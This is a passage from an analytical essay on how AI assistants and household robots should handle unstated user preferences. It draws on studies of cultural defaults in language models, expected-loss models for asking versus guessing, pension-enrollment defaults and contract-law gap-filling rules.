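By the earlier estimate, the variance among individuals within a society is 5 to 13 times the variance between societies, so country accounts for 7 to 17 percent (1/14 to 1/6) of the variance among people worldwide. The best model's corrected correlation is 0.40, so its estimates capture about 16 percent (0.40²) of that portion, or 1 to 3 percent of the total variance.

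For an average behaviour in this survey, a model given only someone's country can account for roughly 1 to 3 percent of the variation in people's views. The figure would be higher for kissing and flirting, and careless answers probably make it too low. Even if the true figure were several times higher, the model could infer little about one person's views from their country.

A country may not have a single norm for the model to learn. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) found in *Whose Norms?* that people agreed less about same-country scenarios than about scenarios involving culturally close or distant countries. The researchers take this as a sign that norms vary within a culture in ways one national label can't capture.

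### What models assume when nobody says

Most people never tell a robot or a chatbot where they are from. Eriksson and colleagues therefore also asked the models to rate the 150 scenarios without naming any society, and compared these ratings with each model's estimates for named societies. The closest match was the United States for GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Opus 4.6 it was Australia, with the United States a close second. Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were also among the nearest.

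This match compares the answers a model gives when nobody names a country with the answers the same model gives about Americans. The match with real Americans was weaker. When Eriksson and colleagues ranked the 90 societies by how close their actual survey answers were to the model's unprompted ones, the United States came between 4th and 24th, depending on the model. The models assume their own picture of America, which may not match Ruth's neighbours even if she is American.

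The models may misjudge a society's conventions in a systematic way. When asked about named societies, all four models rated behaviour as less acceptable than residents did, by an average of 0.19 to 0.64 points. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a related study in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of non-Western ones. So even a Western user can't assume that a Western default is accurate.

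Which country the model assumes matters little for this kind of question. The unprompted answers were 0.11 to 0.20 points from the estimates for the closest society and 0.19 to 0.30 points from the average of all 90. The models' estimates for a named society were wrong by 0.68 to 0.93 points on average. Because the estimates differ so little between societies, switching from one society to another usually changes the answer by less than the existing error.

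#### Open requests

Requests for advice are different, because the right answer can change completely from one country to another. *LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested four small and mid-sized models on requests such as "I need recommendations for reliable mobile carriers." Each request came from an invented user with a particular country, religion, age group or other characteristic. When the models received only the request, their answers fitted the user's country about 10 percent of the time. When they also received the country, this rose to 99.7 percent.

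The models showed bias by assuming a Western setting, often the United States, in most answers. The 10 percent alone doesn't measure this bias, because a model that sees only the request has to guess among several countries, and any guess will be wrong for most users. Okite and colleagues point out that the models neither said that the answer depended on the country nor asked which one it was. A user in Nigeria will notice at once if a list of carriers is American, but may not notice when advice is based on American mealtimes or American ideas of a polite message.

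Missing information about the user did less harm where one cautious answer suits nearly everyone. Without it, the models' answers were still safe for the user's medical condition 74 percent of the time, because the models tended to give careful, general advice. For religion, where one request was for nacho toppings, the figure was only 25 percent.

The jump to 99.7 percent is compatible with the finding that a country's name helps so little, because the two studies tested different things. Okite and colleagues had another language model pick the country that each answer seemed to be meant for, so a list of Nigerian carriers passes whether or not any of them suits the person who asked. Their result shows that models can recall well-known facts about a country once the country is clear. Eriksson and colleagues gave models the harder task of judging how strict people in that country are about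 ordinary behaviour compared with people elsewhere.

Knowing the family's country would answer only some of the robot's questions in Paul's kitchen. If the robot were told that the family is Japanese, it would probably lay chopsticks and put out slippers, since both customs are well known. But it couldn't learn from any country's name that this family keeps its bread in the freezer, has dinner at five, or locks up the medicines. Naming the country might even do harm if the family were Japanese but ate with forks, because the robot would abandon a default that happened to be right and follow the stereotype instead.

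#### Is the default simply Western?

The five countries that Eriksson and colleagues list as close to the models' unprompted answers are all mainly English-speaking, and the prompts were in English. A question in English is some evidence that the person asking lives in such a country, and a person with nothing else to go on might make the same guess. Their finding therefore doesn't fit the view that models learn Western conventions and project them onto everyone else. It also doesn't show what the models would assume if prompted in Hindi or Portuguese.

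Eriksson and colleagues also measured how much of each society's departure from the worldwide average the models recovered. All four models recovered the most for societies in Asia. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average slope was 0.44 in Asia and 0.29 in the West, although the uncertainty ranges overlap slightly. The models may recover more for Asian societies because these differ from the average in ways that people often write about.

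The models' errors were smaller in richer and more developed countries, with correlations between development and error of −0.52 to −0.77. Most of this pattern disappeared once Eriksson and colleagues accounted for how unusual each society's norms were and how sharply its people distinguished between scenarios. A model can be more accurate about Sweden than about a poorer country only because Swedish answers are easier to predict.

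On balance, the models lean towards English-speaking countries in both ratings and advice when the prompt doesn't name a country. There is much weaker evidence that they understand those countries well, or that all their errors about the rest of the world come from treating it as America.

### Tests with one right answer

Developers usually test a model's common sense with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with answers that the designers consider correct. Nguyen and colleagues object that where people disagree about what is obvious, a high score shows only that the model agrees with the designers. Someone who disagreed with the designers could write different answers, and the same model could score poorly. Nguyen and colleagues cite checks of existing common-sense benchmarks in which new annotators disagreed with up to a quarter of the official answers.

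A benchmark about unstated wishes should be especially open to this objection. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models on 205 requests to an assistant on a simulated iPhone. Each request sounds simple but has unstated requirements that the assistant can discover by looking around the phone. The assistant can't ask the user anything, and it passes only if it meets every requirement on a checklist.

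| Category | Requests | Example | Unstated requirement | Best pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reasoning | 70 | Turn on Do Not Disturb (during a medical appointment) | Emergency contacts can still get through | 51.4% (GPT-5.2-pro) |
| Catastrophic risk | 56 | Delete old documents to free up space | Active projects and files without a backup stay | 50.0% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Privacy and security | 46 | Forward an email thread to a new vendor | Internal comments on pricing come out first | 47.8% (GPT-5.2-pro) |
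| Accessibility | 33 | Set up video calling (for a user with impaired vision) | Large fonts, high contrast and voice guidance | 48.5% (GPT-5) |

The best model overall, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3 percent of the requests, and the weakest, the small Gemma 3n, passed 4.9 percent. GPT-5.2-pro met 72.7 percent of the individual requirements, so it often failed by missing only one or two. More reasoning time didn't reliably help, changing the models' pass rates by between −3.4 and +1.5 percentage points.

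Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a request only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed. The pass rates are therefore useful for comparing models, but not for estimating how often an assistant would fail ordinary requests, so they don't mean that the best model misses something in half of them.

#### Which requirements would everyone share?

Many of the requirements hold for almost anyone. In one case, a user wants captions for a lecture playing through an Apple TV, and most models turned on captions on the phone, which had no effect. Anyone who asks for captions wants them on the screen showing the video. In another case, two people want to share a pair of earbuds, one each, which requires settings that send the full sound to both sides. Such requirements follow from the user's stated goal and how the device works, so they depend little on who designed the test.

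Other requirements depend on what a particular person values:

- A user wants to send a youth sports roster to a tournament organiser. To pass, the assistant has to leave out home addresses and parents' phone numbers and keep only names, ages and emergency contacts. A coach in a small town, where the organiser drives half the team home, might want the addresses included. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter acknowledge that expectations about sharing as little data as possible may vary between cultures and contexts.
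- A user in Kenya has a phone set to Swahili, which the phone's live captions don't support. To pass, the assistant has to choose British English captions. Models failed to do so in 88 percent of such cases. But someone who set their phone to Swahili may not read English comfortably, and may prefer to hear that captions aren't available. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter concede only that the case may test knowledge of the iPhone more than reasoning.
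- A user who wants fewer distractions while reading has ocean sounds playing. Agents turned the sounds off and failed because they didn't restore them afterwards. Some people would want them back, others would be glad of the quiet, and a third group wouldn't have wanted the assistant to touch them in the first place.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tried to keep their own quirks out of the requests. After one of them revised a request, two other experts had to agree that it reflected shared expectations. This check removes eccentric requirements but lets many contested ones through. If 70 percent of people share an expectation, two reviewers picked at random will both accept it 49 percent of the time (0.7²). Reviewers with similar jobs and backgrounds will probably agree more often.

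A language model also helped design the requests. It wrote the first draft of each one and, whenever an agent passed, revised it to make the agent fail. If that model leans towards American expectations, some of those expectations may have ended up in the checklists, and other models that lean the same way would get credit for sharing them.

Nguyen and colleagues' objection therefore applies to part of this benchmark. Most of the failures that Sirdeshmukh and Wetter describe in detail come from not checking the phone's state or not knowing how its settings interact, which are faults in any country. But a single pass rate combines these faults with disagreements about privacy or language, and they don't report how many of the 205 requests involve each. They say that their requirements may not represent the expectations of users across cultures and age groups.

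Nguyen and colleagues propose dropping the official answers and instead scoring a model by how well it matches a surveyed population. This makes clear whose common sense the score reflects, and anyone can repeat the test with a different population. But the score still rewards agreement with the majority, so if most people refrigerate their eggs, a robot would lose points for correctly putting Paul's in the bowl.

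## When does it cost least to follow the majority, learn the person or ask?

Putting Paul's eggs in the fridge inconveniences him, but so would asking him about every item in the shopping. Which is worse depends on how many households share his habit, how much a wrong guess matters and how often the same situation comes up. A small decision model with invented numbers shows how these factors combine.

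### A single shopping trip

Let p be the share of households that want what the majority wants, L the cost of a wrong guess, and c the cost to the principal of answering a question. On its first day in a home, a robot that imputes the population default is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it asks, it pays c and then gets the answer right. It should therefore impute when

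(1 − p)L < c,

which is the same as p > 1 − c/L, and ask when the expected loss is larger than c.

Suppose a household's loss is 10 if the robot misplaces its eggs and 1 if the robot asks a question. If 80 percent of households refrigerate their eggs, following the majority has an expected loss of 2, so the robot should ask. If 95 percent do, the expected loss is 0.5, and the robot should put the eggs in the fridge. The break-even majority is 90 percent here, but it rises with the loss from a mistake. It is 50 percent for a loss of 2, such as from the wrong forks, and 99 percent for a loss of 100.

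People seem to roughly weigh the same two things when deciding whether to ask: how ambiguous the request is and how serious a mistake would be. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) had 120 people imagine requests such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. They were much more inclined to ask when the request was ambiguous, and slightly more inclined when a mistake would be serious, as when breaking down a door with a sledgehammer. But they were no more inclined to ask with three possibilities than with two, even though a blind guess would be wrong two times in three instead of one in two.

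Answers can also be wrong. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) analyzes a robot that has failed at a task and must choose a repair. The right repair costs 1, a wrong one adds 10, and a question costs 3. If people always answered correctly, the robot should ask whenever its own diagnosis had less than a 70 percent chance of being right. Because some answers in the example are vague or wrong, the threshold drops to about 59 percent. It rises to 82 percent if a question costs 1 and falls to 24 percent if it costs 6. At a cost of 10, the robot should never ask.

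This calculation should use the robot's own accuracy, which may be lower than p. Suppose 95 percent of households refrigerate their eggs, but the robot has only an 80 percent chance of correctly identifying the popular option. Its guess is then right 77 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05), and it should ask. A language model that assigns the same confidence to contested and settled habits would get this calculation wrong with no visible sign of the error.

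The value of c also varies, because a question disrupts Paul more while he is on the phone. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) points out that an agent that searches for missing information uses its own time and leaves the human free to help others, and that it can do other work while it waits for an answer. The robot could look for a bowl of eggs before interrupting Paul, or put away the tins until he is free.

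When an instruction omits ten features, each with a 90 percent majority, a robot that follows the majority on all of them makes one mistake on average, for an expected loss of 10. Asking about all ten also adds up to a loss of 10 if each question is as annoying as the first. The tenth question in a row is probably more annoying, so the robot should first ask about the features where following the majority has the largest expected loss, (1 − p)L.

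Sometimes offering every option is an easy way to avoid both guessing and asking. In another of Tsvilodub and colleagues' experiments, participants played a bartender whose customer asked what drinks there were. When the list was short and participants didn't know what the customer liked, they tended to name every drink. The robot could similarly lay both forks and chopsticks, although this approach doesn't work for eggs.

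### The same eggs every week

Most households buy eggs repeatedly, so the comparison depends on what happens after a mistake. Suppose Paul notices the eggs in the fridge on the first day and tells the robot, which remembers. The expected cost of imputing is then (1 − p)L, however many shopping trips follow. Asking costs c once if the robot remembers the answer, so the inequality is the same as for a single trip.

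If Paul never says anything, the robot makes the same mistake every week. Over n trips, the expected loss from following the majority is n(1 − p)L, while the loss from asking once and remembering the answer is still c. With a 95 percent majority, 50 trips a year, L = 10 and c = 1, the expected loss is 25 from following the majority and 1 from asking. The robot should therefore have asked, even though asking would not be worthwhile for a single trip.

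Most cases fall in between. Let r be the chance that the household reports a given mistake. In a home that differs from the majority, the expected number of mistakes over n trips is (1 − (1 − r)ⁿ)/r, which approaches 1/r as n grows. The table shows the expected loss from imputing over 50 trips, with L = 10. Asking once and remembering the answer has a loss of 1.

| Chance that the household reports each mistake | 80% majority | 95% majority | 99% majority |
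|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 20% | 10 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| 0% | 100 | 25 | 5 |

If households report only one mistake in ten, even a majority of 99 percent is barely large enough to justify imputing.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, using software that books travel, shops and schedules meetings for simulated users. In their example, asking about a seat preference carries a penalty of 0.15, and knowing it improves each booking by 0.05. Asking loses 0.10 on a single booking, so an agent that considers only the current task never asks, but over four bookings the answer is worth 0.20. Among the missing preferences that were worth learning over 20 tasks and that the agent had the budget to ask about, 34.4 percent were worth asking about only because of their future uses. An agent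 that valued questions by the current task alone learned 5.1 percent of these, while one that counted future uses learned 80.3 percent.

Counting future uses doesn't justify asking about everything. Over ten tasks, an agent that asked about every unknown preference left the simulated users worse off than one that never asked, with a net score of 4.9 against 6.3. Wang and colleagues' method reached 6.8, only slightly above the rule based on the current task. They also computed an ideal schedule of questions, using the hidden answers and the actual future tasks. It covered fewer than half of the preferences that helped only through reuse, and never required asking about one before the first task that used it. A robot that works this way could wait until there are eggs to put away before asking Paul about them, instead of interviewing him on its first morning.

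### Do people report mistakes?

The best choice depends a good deal on r, which designers sometimes assume is 1. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that compares the value of asking now with the value of acting and being corrected later. When users could correct its answers to ambiguous questions, the assistant asked fewer clarifying questions and needed fewer questions and corrections in total. Asking less is sensible if corrections are reliable and take little effort, but the user in these tests was another language model, which corrected every answer it judged to have missed its intent.

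Real users are less dependable. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used a language model to classify 100,000 English conversations between people and ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. In 79 percent of the conversations where something went wrong, the user gave no overt sign of it. One common type was a "silent mismatch", in which the reply served a different goal from the user's but was plausible enough that the user didn't object. This is much like what happens when an assistant fills in an omitted feature with the wrong value.

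People probably complain more often than the 79 percent suggests. In 63 percent of all conversations, the user wrote only one message, so they had no chance to object later. Among longer conversations, the share of failures without a sign fell to 50 percent. Potts and Sudhof also generated replies from newer models to 2,000 of the old requests and found far fewer failures, most of them still invisible. But no user saw those replies, so we can't tell from them whether people now complain more. Mistakes are also easier to discover in a household than in a chat, since Paul will find his eggs in the fridge sooner or later, while someone who receives a wrong answer may never learn that it was wrong.

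People who do notice may still say nothing. In interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026), several chatbot users said that under time pressure they accepted a flawed reply and fixed it themselves because that was faster. Inexperienced users often gave up because they didn't know they could give feedback. Paul may well move the eggs to the bowl every week without a word, since that takes a few seconds and explaining takes longer. This is reasonable each week, but over a year it takes him more time than one explanation would have.

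Telling an assistant your preferences is also more useful if the assistant remembers them. In a human study in *MultiSessionCollab* (2026), people working with an agent that remembered their preferences needed fewer turns to get a satisfactory answer in later sessions.

### Harm that comes before the correction

Later corrections don't help if the first mistake does the harm. Suppose 95 percent of households keep their medicines in the bathroom cabinet, and the other 5 percent lock them away because of a small child. If the robot uses the cabinet in one of those 5 percent, the nuisance counts as a loss of 10, as before, but there is also a 1 in 100 chance that the child finds the tablets before an adult does. If that harm counts as a loss of 10,000, the expected loss from a wrong guess is 10 + 100 = 110, and the expected loss from imputing is 0.05 × 110 = 5.5. The robot should ask, even if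 it could rely on Paul to correct it the same evening.

It might do better by following the minority. Suppose locking up the medicines causes a household without children a loss of 0.5, because someone has to fetch the key. Locking them up in every household then has an expected loss of 0.95 × 0.5, or about 0.48, which is less than the loss from asking a question. With a 95 percent majority, the population default has the lower expected loss of the two guesses as long as a mistake harms the minority less than 19 times as much as it harms the majority (0.95/0.05). Here the ratio is 220. The loss from locking would be larger for someone who needs an inhaler at night and can't find the key.

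### The same majority, different people

Whether learning about one person is worthwhile depends on more than the majority share p. Suppose a robot lays the table without soup spoons, which is right on 80 percent of evenings in every home because everyone has soup about one evening in five. It also puts eggs in the fridge, which is always right in 80 percent of homes and always wrong in the rest. In both cases, the robot makes a mistake one time in five. After seeing a family move the eggs to a bowl once, it knows where that family's eggs go from then on, but it learns almost nothing about tomorrow's dinner from seeing them take out soup spoons once.

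The soup spoons are an example of within-person variation, and the eggs are an example of between-person variation. Real habits usually involve both, and we can use basic probability theory to work out how much one observation should count.

Let θ be the share of occasions on which a particular household wants the majority's option. A robot new to the home doesn't know θ, but it may know how θ varies across homes. It can express this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over θ that it holds before seeing any evidence about this household. A convenient choice is the Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), which works as if the robot had already seen the household want the majority's option a times and something else b times. The numbers a and b don't have to be whole. The robot's estimate of θ is a/(a + b), and each new observation adds 1 to either a or b.

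Beta(80, 20) and Beta(0.8, 0.2) both give a starting estimate of 0.80, but they describe different populations. Under Beta(80, 20), nearly every household has a θ between 0.72 and 0.88, as with the soup spoons. Under Beta(0.8, 0.2), about half of households want the majority's option at least 95 percent of the time, and about one in six want it less than half the time.

| | Beta(80, 20) | Beta(0.8, 0.2) |
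|---|---|---|
| Estimate before any observation | 80/100 = 0.80 | 0.8/1 = 0.80 |
| After one contrary observation | 80/101 = 0.79 | 0.8/2 = 0.40 |
| After two | 80/102 = 0.78 | 0.8/3 = 0.27 |
| Share of the variance that lies between households | 1% | 50% |
| Chance that two different households want the same thing | 68% | 68% |
| Chance that one household wants the same thing twice | 68% | 84% |

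The between-household share of the variance, 1/(a + b + 1), is also the weight that the first observation gets. A contrary first observation therefore moves the estimate 1 percent of the way from 0.80 to 0 in one population and half of the way in the other.

The same figures show how much learning can reduce losses. If a wrong guess means a loss of 10, a robot that always follows the majority loses 2 per occasion in either population. Knowing each household's θ exactly would reduce that loss to about 1.1 in the second population but leave it at 2 in the first, where the majority's option remains the best guess in practically every home. The earlier advice to ask once and remember the answer therefore applies only to wishes that are fairly stable. For the soup spoons, the robot would have to ask every evening or look at what is on the stove.

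A single contrary observation can also be a reason to ask instead of switching. At an estimate of 0.40, the minority's option is now the better guess, but its expected loss is still 4, compared with a loss of 1 for asking. Asking "Where do you usually keep the eggs?" also gets Paul to describe his habit, and the robot learns more from that than from seeing what he did on one more day.

#### Where the prior comes from

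Surveying each household once can't distinguish the two populations, since both produce 80 percent. That requires observing the same households more than once. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, explain how a learner can get the spread from such data, using an example by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. If someone empties several bags of marbles and finds that some hold only black ones and others only white ones, they can draw one black marble from a new bag and be fairly sure that the rest are black too. If the earlier bags had each held both colors, they could infer little from the same draw.

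Kemp and colleagues' model learns the colours in each bag and how uniform bags usually are at the same time. They compare it with an older experiment in which people heard about one brown-skinned, obese member of an invented island tribe. Participants concluded that most of the tribe had brown skin, but gave a much lower estimate for obesity, because they expected skin colour to be uniform within a tribe and weight to vary. A company with robots in many homes could similarly learn that the place for eggs is stable within a household and the place for soup spoons isn't, and then need only one observation of Paul's bowl.

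### Who pays for a majority default?

Expected losses don't show who bears them. Over 50 occasions without corrections, soup-spoon mistakes and egg mistakes both cause an average loss of 100 per home. But every home loses about 100 from the soup-spoon mistakes, while one home in five loses 500 from the egg mistakes and the others lose nothing. One can therefore object that a fixed population default is unfair, because it puts the whole loss on the same minority every time. The objection is most serious for between-person variation, which is also where learning helps most. It is even more serious if the same households are in the minority on many features, such as eggs, shoes and mealtimes, because their losses add up.

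A defender of the majority default can reply that every fixed default fails somebody, and that this one fails the fewest. Asking everyone would make four households in five answer an unnecessary question. A household in the minority can correct the robot once and then have a cost of 10 instead of 500.

This reply is reasonable for a visible, harmless mistake in the home of someone who is comfortable giving orders to a machine. It is weaker in other cases. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) sorted chatbot users by their skill in working with AI and found that the least fluent users raised no visible objection to 85.6 percent of failures, compared with 22.1 percent for the highly fluent. The fluent users had more failures overall, apparently because they push back and refine more, so they weren't simply better served. But if unusual households correct the robot as rarely as the least fluent users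 correct a chatbot, the right to correct it will not help them much. Nobody seems to have measured how much the two groups overlap.

Learning from behaviour can also favour the majority when the evidence is noisy. Suppose 10 percent of households keep eggs in a bowl, and the robot has a cue, such as an empty bowl on the counter, that identifies both kinds of household correctly 80 percent of the time. When the cue points to the bowl, the chance that the household uses one is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or 31 percent. A robot that follows the odds will still use the fridge, so it gets every bowl household wrong even though it looked for evidence in each home. It would do better to ask whenever the cue points to the bowl. *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (2025) proves a related result for recommendation systems. When errors in measuring people's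 tastes are symmetric, minority content gets at most its fair share, and the minority's satisfaction falls faster than the majority's.

Part of the unfairness comes from counting how many people prefer a reply and ignoring how strongly they feel. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example in which 90 percent of users prefer one reply by only half a point and the other 10 percent find it offensive. A common method of training language models on people's choices between replies favours the majority's reply. Maximising average satisfaction would favour the other reply if the majority's choice costs each minority user more than 4.5 points, since 0.1 × 4.5 = 0.9 × 0.5. The locked medicine box is a similar case.

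Weighing losses doesn't settle what is fair, however. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that weighting groups by size, weighting them equally and protecting whoever is worst off express different moral priorities. Someone who wants to make the worst-off household as well off as possible would have the robot ask about the eggs however large the majority, because a question is a loss of 1 for each household and a wrong guess is a loss of 10 for somebody. With a 99 percent majority, 99 households would answer a question for the sake of one. Many people would find that excessive for eggs but obviously right for medicines.

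### Pension savers who never opt out

Economists have studied a similar choice between following a default and asking. The people they studied often failed to correct a default that didn't suit them. Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, examined a large American financial company that changed how new employees joined its retirement savings plan. Until November 1997, they had to return a form within 30 days saying whether they wanted to join, and only 5 percent failed to return it. After that, they had to telephone to enrol, and those who did nothing stayed out.

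Three months after being hired, 69 percent of employees who had to choose were in the plan, compared with 41 percent of those who had to call. The second group took about 30 months to reach 69 percent. Forced choice didn't seem to make people choose carelessly. On average, they immediately picked a savings rate close to what similar employees under the telephone system had after 30 months.

This wasn't a randomised experiment. The company also switched from paper to telephone and improved the plan at the same time, although the improvements should have narrowed the gap by raising enrolment in the second group.

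#### Three kinds of enrolment

To find out when a default is better than a forced choice, Carroll and colleagues modelled an employee whose ideal savings rate is s and whose employer has set the default at d. The employee can switch to s in any period, but the effort this takes varies from period to period. An employee who doesn't switch loses κ(s − d)² that period, where κ sets the scale. Because the distance is squared, the loss is tiny when the default is close to s and grows quickly as the default gets further away. With κ = 100, the value in their illustrations, the employee loses 0.04 per period if the default is 2 percentage points off and 1 if it is 10 points off.

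Employees in the model also procrastinate about switching because they give extra weight to the present. Those at a moderate distance from the default can therefore lose the most. Staying with the default hurts them a good deal over time but not enough to make them act, while employees further away switch immediately.

The employer can't see anyone's s and sets one policy for everybody. Carroll and colleagues prove that, when people procrastinate at all, the best policy is always one of three:

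- A centre default, in the middle of the range of ideal rates, is best when people want similar things and procrastinate little.
- An offset default, towards one end of the range, can be best when people want different things but procrastinate only mildly. Those far from it switch at once, and those near it can wait for a convenient moment.
- A forced choice, which they call an active decision, is best when people procrastinate a lot. With moderate procrastination, it is best only if their wishes also vary enough.

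An offset default pushes some people to leave it quickly. Carroll and colleagues show that, contrary to intuition, this can be better than a default that few people leave. In their model, forcing a choice is equivalent to setting a default so bad that everyone abandons it at once. A robot could force a choice this way by leaving the eggs in the middle of the dining table.

#### From employees to users

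For someone designing an agent, the most useful finding is that silence is poor evidence of satisfaction. Many employees who didn't join the plan under the telephone system would have joined if someone had made them choose. A robot that has put Paul's eggs in the fridge for a year without complaint shouldn't conclude that he likes them there. How far the robot's choice is from what people want also matters, since a household will soon object if the robot throws the eggs away but may put up with a slightly wrong shelf for years.

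Variation matters for a robot too, but the employer had a single policy for the whole company, while a robot can learn about each household. Carroll and colleagues note that their results still hold if an employer sets defaults for subgroups, as long as s then means the wishes that still vary within a subgroup. For a robot, the relevant variation is the uncertainty that remains after it has looked around the kitchen, and it may no longer need to ask once it has seen the bowl.

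Other parts of the model fit less well. A savings rate is a number, so a default in the middle is close to everyone's ideal, but there is no halfway point between a fridge and a bowl. Even for mealtimes, a compromise can fail. If Ruth eats dinner at seven and Paul eats at five, six is wrong for both.

People may also stay silent for different reasons. Carroll and colleagues looked at a survey about retirement saving that researchers had mailed to 1,503 employees of another company who hadn't enrolled. Of the 123 who answered, and so had thought about the subject, 3.3 percent enrolled in the next four months, compared with 3.7 percent of those who didn't answer. Reminders seem to do little for people who are putting off a decision they already know about. But a short message such as "The eggs are in the fridge" might be enough for a user to correct an assumption they didn't know the assistant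 had made. It would probably do less for the chatbot users who found it quicker to fix things themselves.

Carroll and colleagues also assume that people know what is best for them. They think this is roughly true of how much to save but not of how to invest the money, for which they recommend a well-chosen default. Paul certainly knows best where his eggs should go, but he may know less than the robot about which programme will shrink a wool jumper, and asking him to choose one would take effort on his part without improving the result.

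Finally, the employees made one important decision, on a form that came with other papers they were legally required to return. A household robot faces dozens of small decisions and has no required paperwork to attach its questions to. If it asks about the eggs the first time it unpacks them, Paul at least has a reason to answer.

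## How do contract law and medicine fill silence?

Judges and doctors often have to decide questions that the people involved never addressed. Two companies may go to court over a delivery date that their contract doesn't mention. A patient may arrive unconscious, having never told anyone whether they would want a ventilator. Both professions have settled rules for which evidence to consult first and what to do when it runs out, and researchers have tested some of the assumptions behind those rules.

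### A missing price and a missing quantity

If a buyer and a seller leave the price out of a sales contract, an American court supplies a reasonable one, but it generally refuses to enforce a contract that leaves out the quantity.

The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner used this contrast in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989) to distinguish two kinds of default rule. A majoritarian default gives the parties what most people in their position would have wanted, much like the population default in a kitchen. A penalty default gives at least one party something they would not want, so that they have a reason to state the term themselves. A default quantity of zero is a penalty default, because nobody signs a sales contract to buy nothing.

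Ayres and Gertner explain the difference by asking who can supply the missing term most easily. A court can look up what wheat sold for in a given week, but how much the buyer needed depends on its stocks and customers, and the parties could have written the number down in seconds. Similarly, if Paul tells his robot to order rice, the robot can reasonably pay the going rate, but other families' orders are a poor guide to how much he wants.

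Another of their examples is *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an English case from 1854. A mill had stopped because of a broken crankshaft. A carrier delivered the shaft late, and the mill's owners sued for lost profits. The court ruled against them because the carrier could not have foreseen that a delay would keep the mill closed.

To illustrate this rule, suppose nine senders in ten lose £10 if a parcel is late and the tenth loses £200. If carriers had to cover every loss, they would charge everyone for the average loss of £29, and the tenth sender would have no reason to mention the larger loss. If carriers owe only the usual £10, the tenth sender has a reason to mention it, and the carrier can then charge more for that parcel and take better care of it.

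This works only if the tenth sender knows that their parcel is unusual. A mill owner probably does, but Paul may well not, so a manufacturer can't defend refrigerating everyone's eggs by arguing that people with other habits will say so. A missing quantity is easier to deal with because anyone can see that it's missing. If the robot won't order rice until Paul names an amount, he doesn't need to know what other households do.

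A rule that forces people to speak is therefore better than guessing when the speaker knows the answer, can give it easily and learns of the gap before it does any damage. The guess must also be bad enough to justify the trouble of making them speak, which is the same comparison as the one between asking and imputing. Some lawyers doubt that courts use such rules deliberately. Eric Posner argued in *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law* (2006) that the usual examples have other explanations. Even if he is right about the courts, a designer can choose such a rule for a robot.

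### Evidence about these parties comes before custom

When a contract is unclear, judges consider how people behave as well as the text. Section 1-303 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that American states have adopted with variations, lists four sources of evidence. A court first tries to read them as consistent. If it can't, the source higher in this table takes priority.

| Source | What it means | Example from Paul's kitchen |
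|---|---|---|
| Express terms | What the parties said or wrote | Paul says that eggs go in the bowl |
| Course of performance | Repeated conduct under this contract that the other party knew about, could have objected to and accepted | The robot has used the bowl for weeks, and Paul has watched it do so |
| Course of dealing | Conduct in earlier transactions between the same parties | The robot used the bowl in Paul's previous flat |
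| Usage of trade | A practice so regular in a place, vocation or trade that people can expect it | Most local households refrigerate eggs |

The code ranks evidence by how closely it concerns the parties, regardless of how much there is. Three deliveries under the present contract can outrank a custom based on thousands of deals between other people. This ranking makes sense for stable differences, such as where a household keeps its eggs, but it would give too much weight to a few observations of things that vary from day to day, such as whether soup spoons are needed.

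Under the code, accepting something without objection counts as course of performance only if there were repeated occasions, the party knew what was happening, and they had an opportunity to object. A year of eggs in the fridge would meet these conditions, but a suggestion that Paul ignored once while on the phone would not. Even after a year, Paul might have been moving the eggs to the bowl himself. Merchants who put up with the wrong goods lose money, so their silence is better evidence of consent than Paul's.

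A court can misread even merchants' silence. Lisa Bernstein, a law professor who studies how industries settle their own disputes, described in *Merchant Law in a Merchant Court* (1996) how grain traders often make allowances for each other while they are on good terms but want the written contract applied strictly once the relationship breaks down. A court that treats those allowances as the real agreement turns a favour into an obligation. A robot could make the same mistake if Paul let it serve dinner late one busy week and it concluded that he no longer minded late dinners.

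### Customs that merchants did not share

The code ranks usage of trade last, but it still assumes that merchants in a trade have common practices that a court can discover. Bernstein tested this assumption in *The Questionable Empirical Basis of Article 2's Incorporation Strategy* (1999), using records from the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when American trade associations in businesses such as hay, grain, textiles and silk tried to write down their customs. The merchants often disagreed about what their customs were, even on basic matters, and practices differed from place to place.

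The hay dealers traded with one another for a living and lost money when they misunderstood each other, yet they could still be wrong about the customs of their trade. Households have much less reason to learn how their neighbours do things, so a family's belief that "everyone" keeps eggs in a bowl is weak evidence about anyone outside the family.

When the parties share no custom, a court that claims to enforce one is choosing one party's habits over the other's. A robot that calls the fridge "the normal place" may likewise be choosing someone else's habits over Paul's.

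### Defaults that need local knowledge

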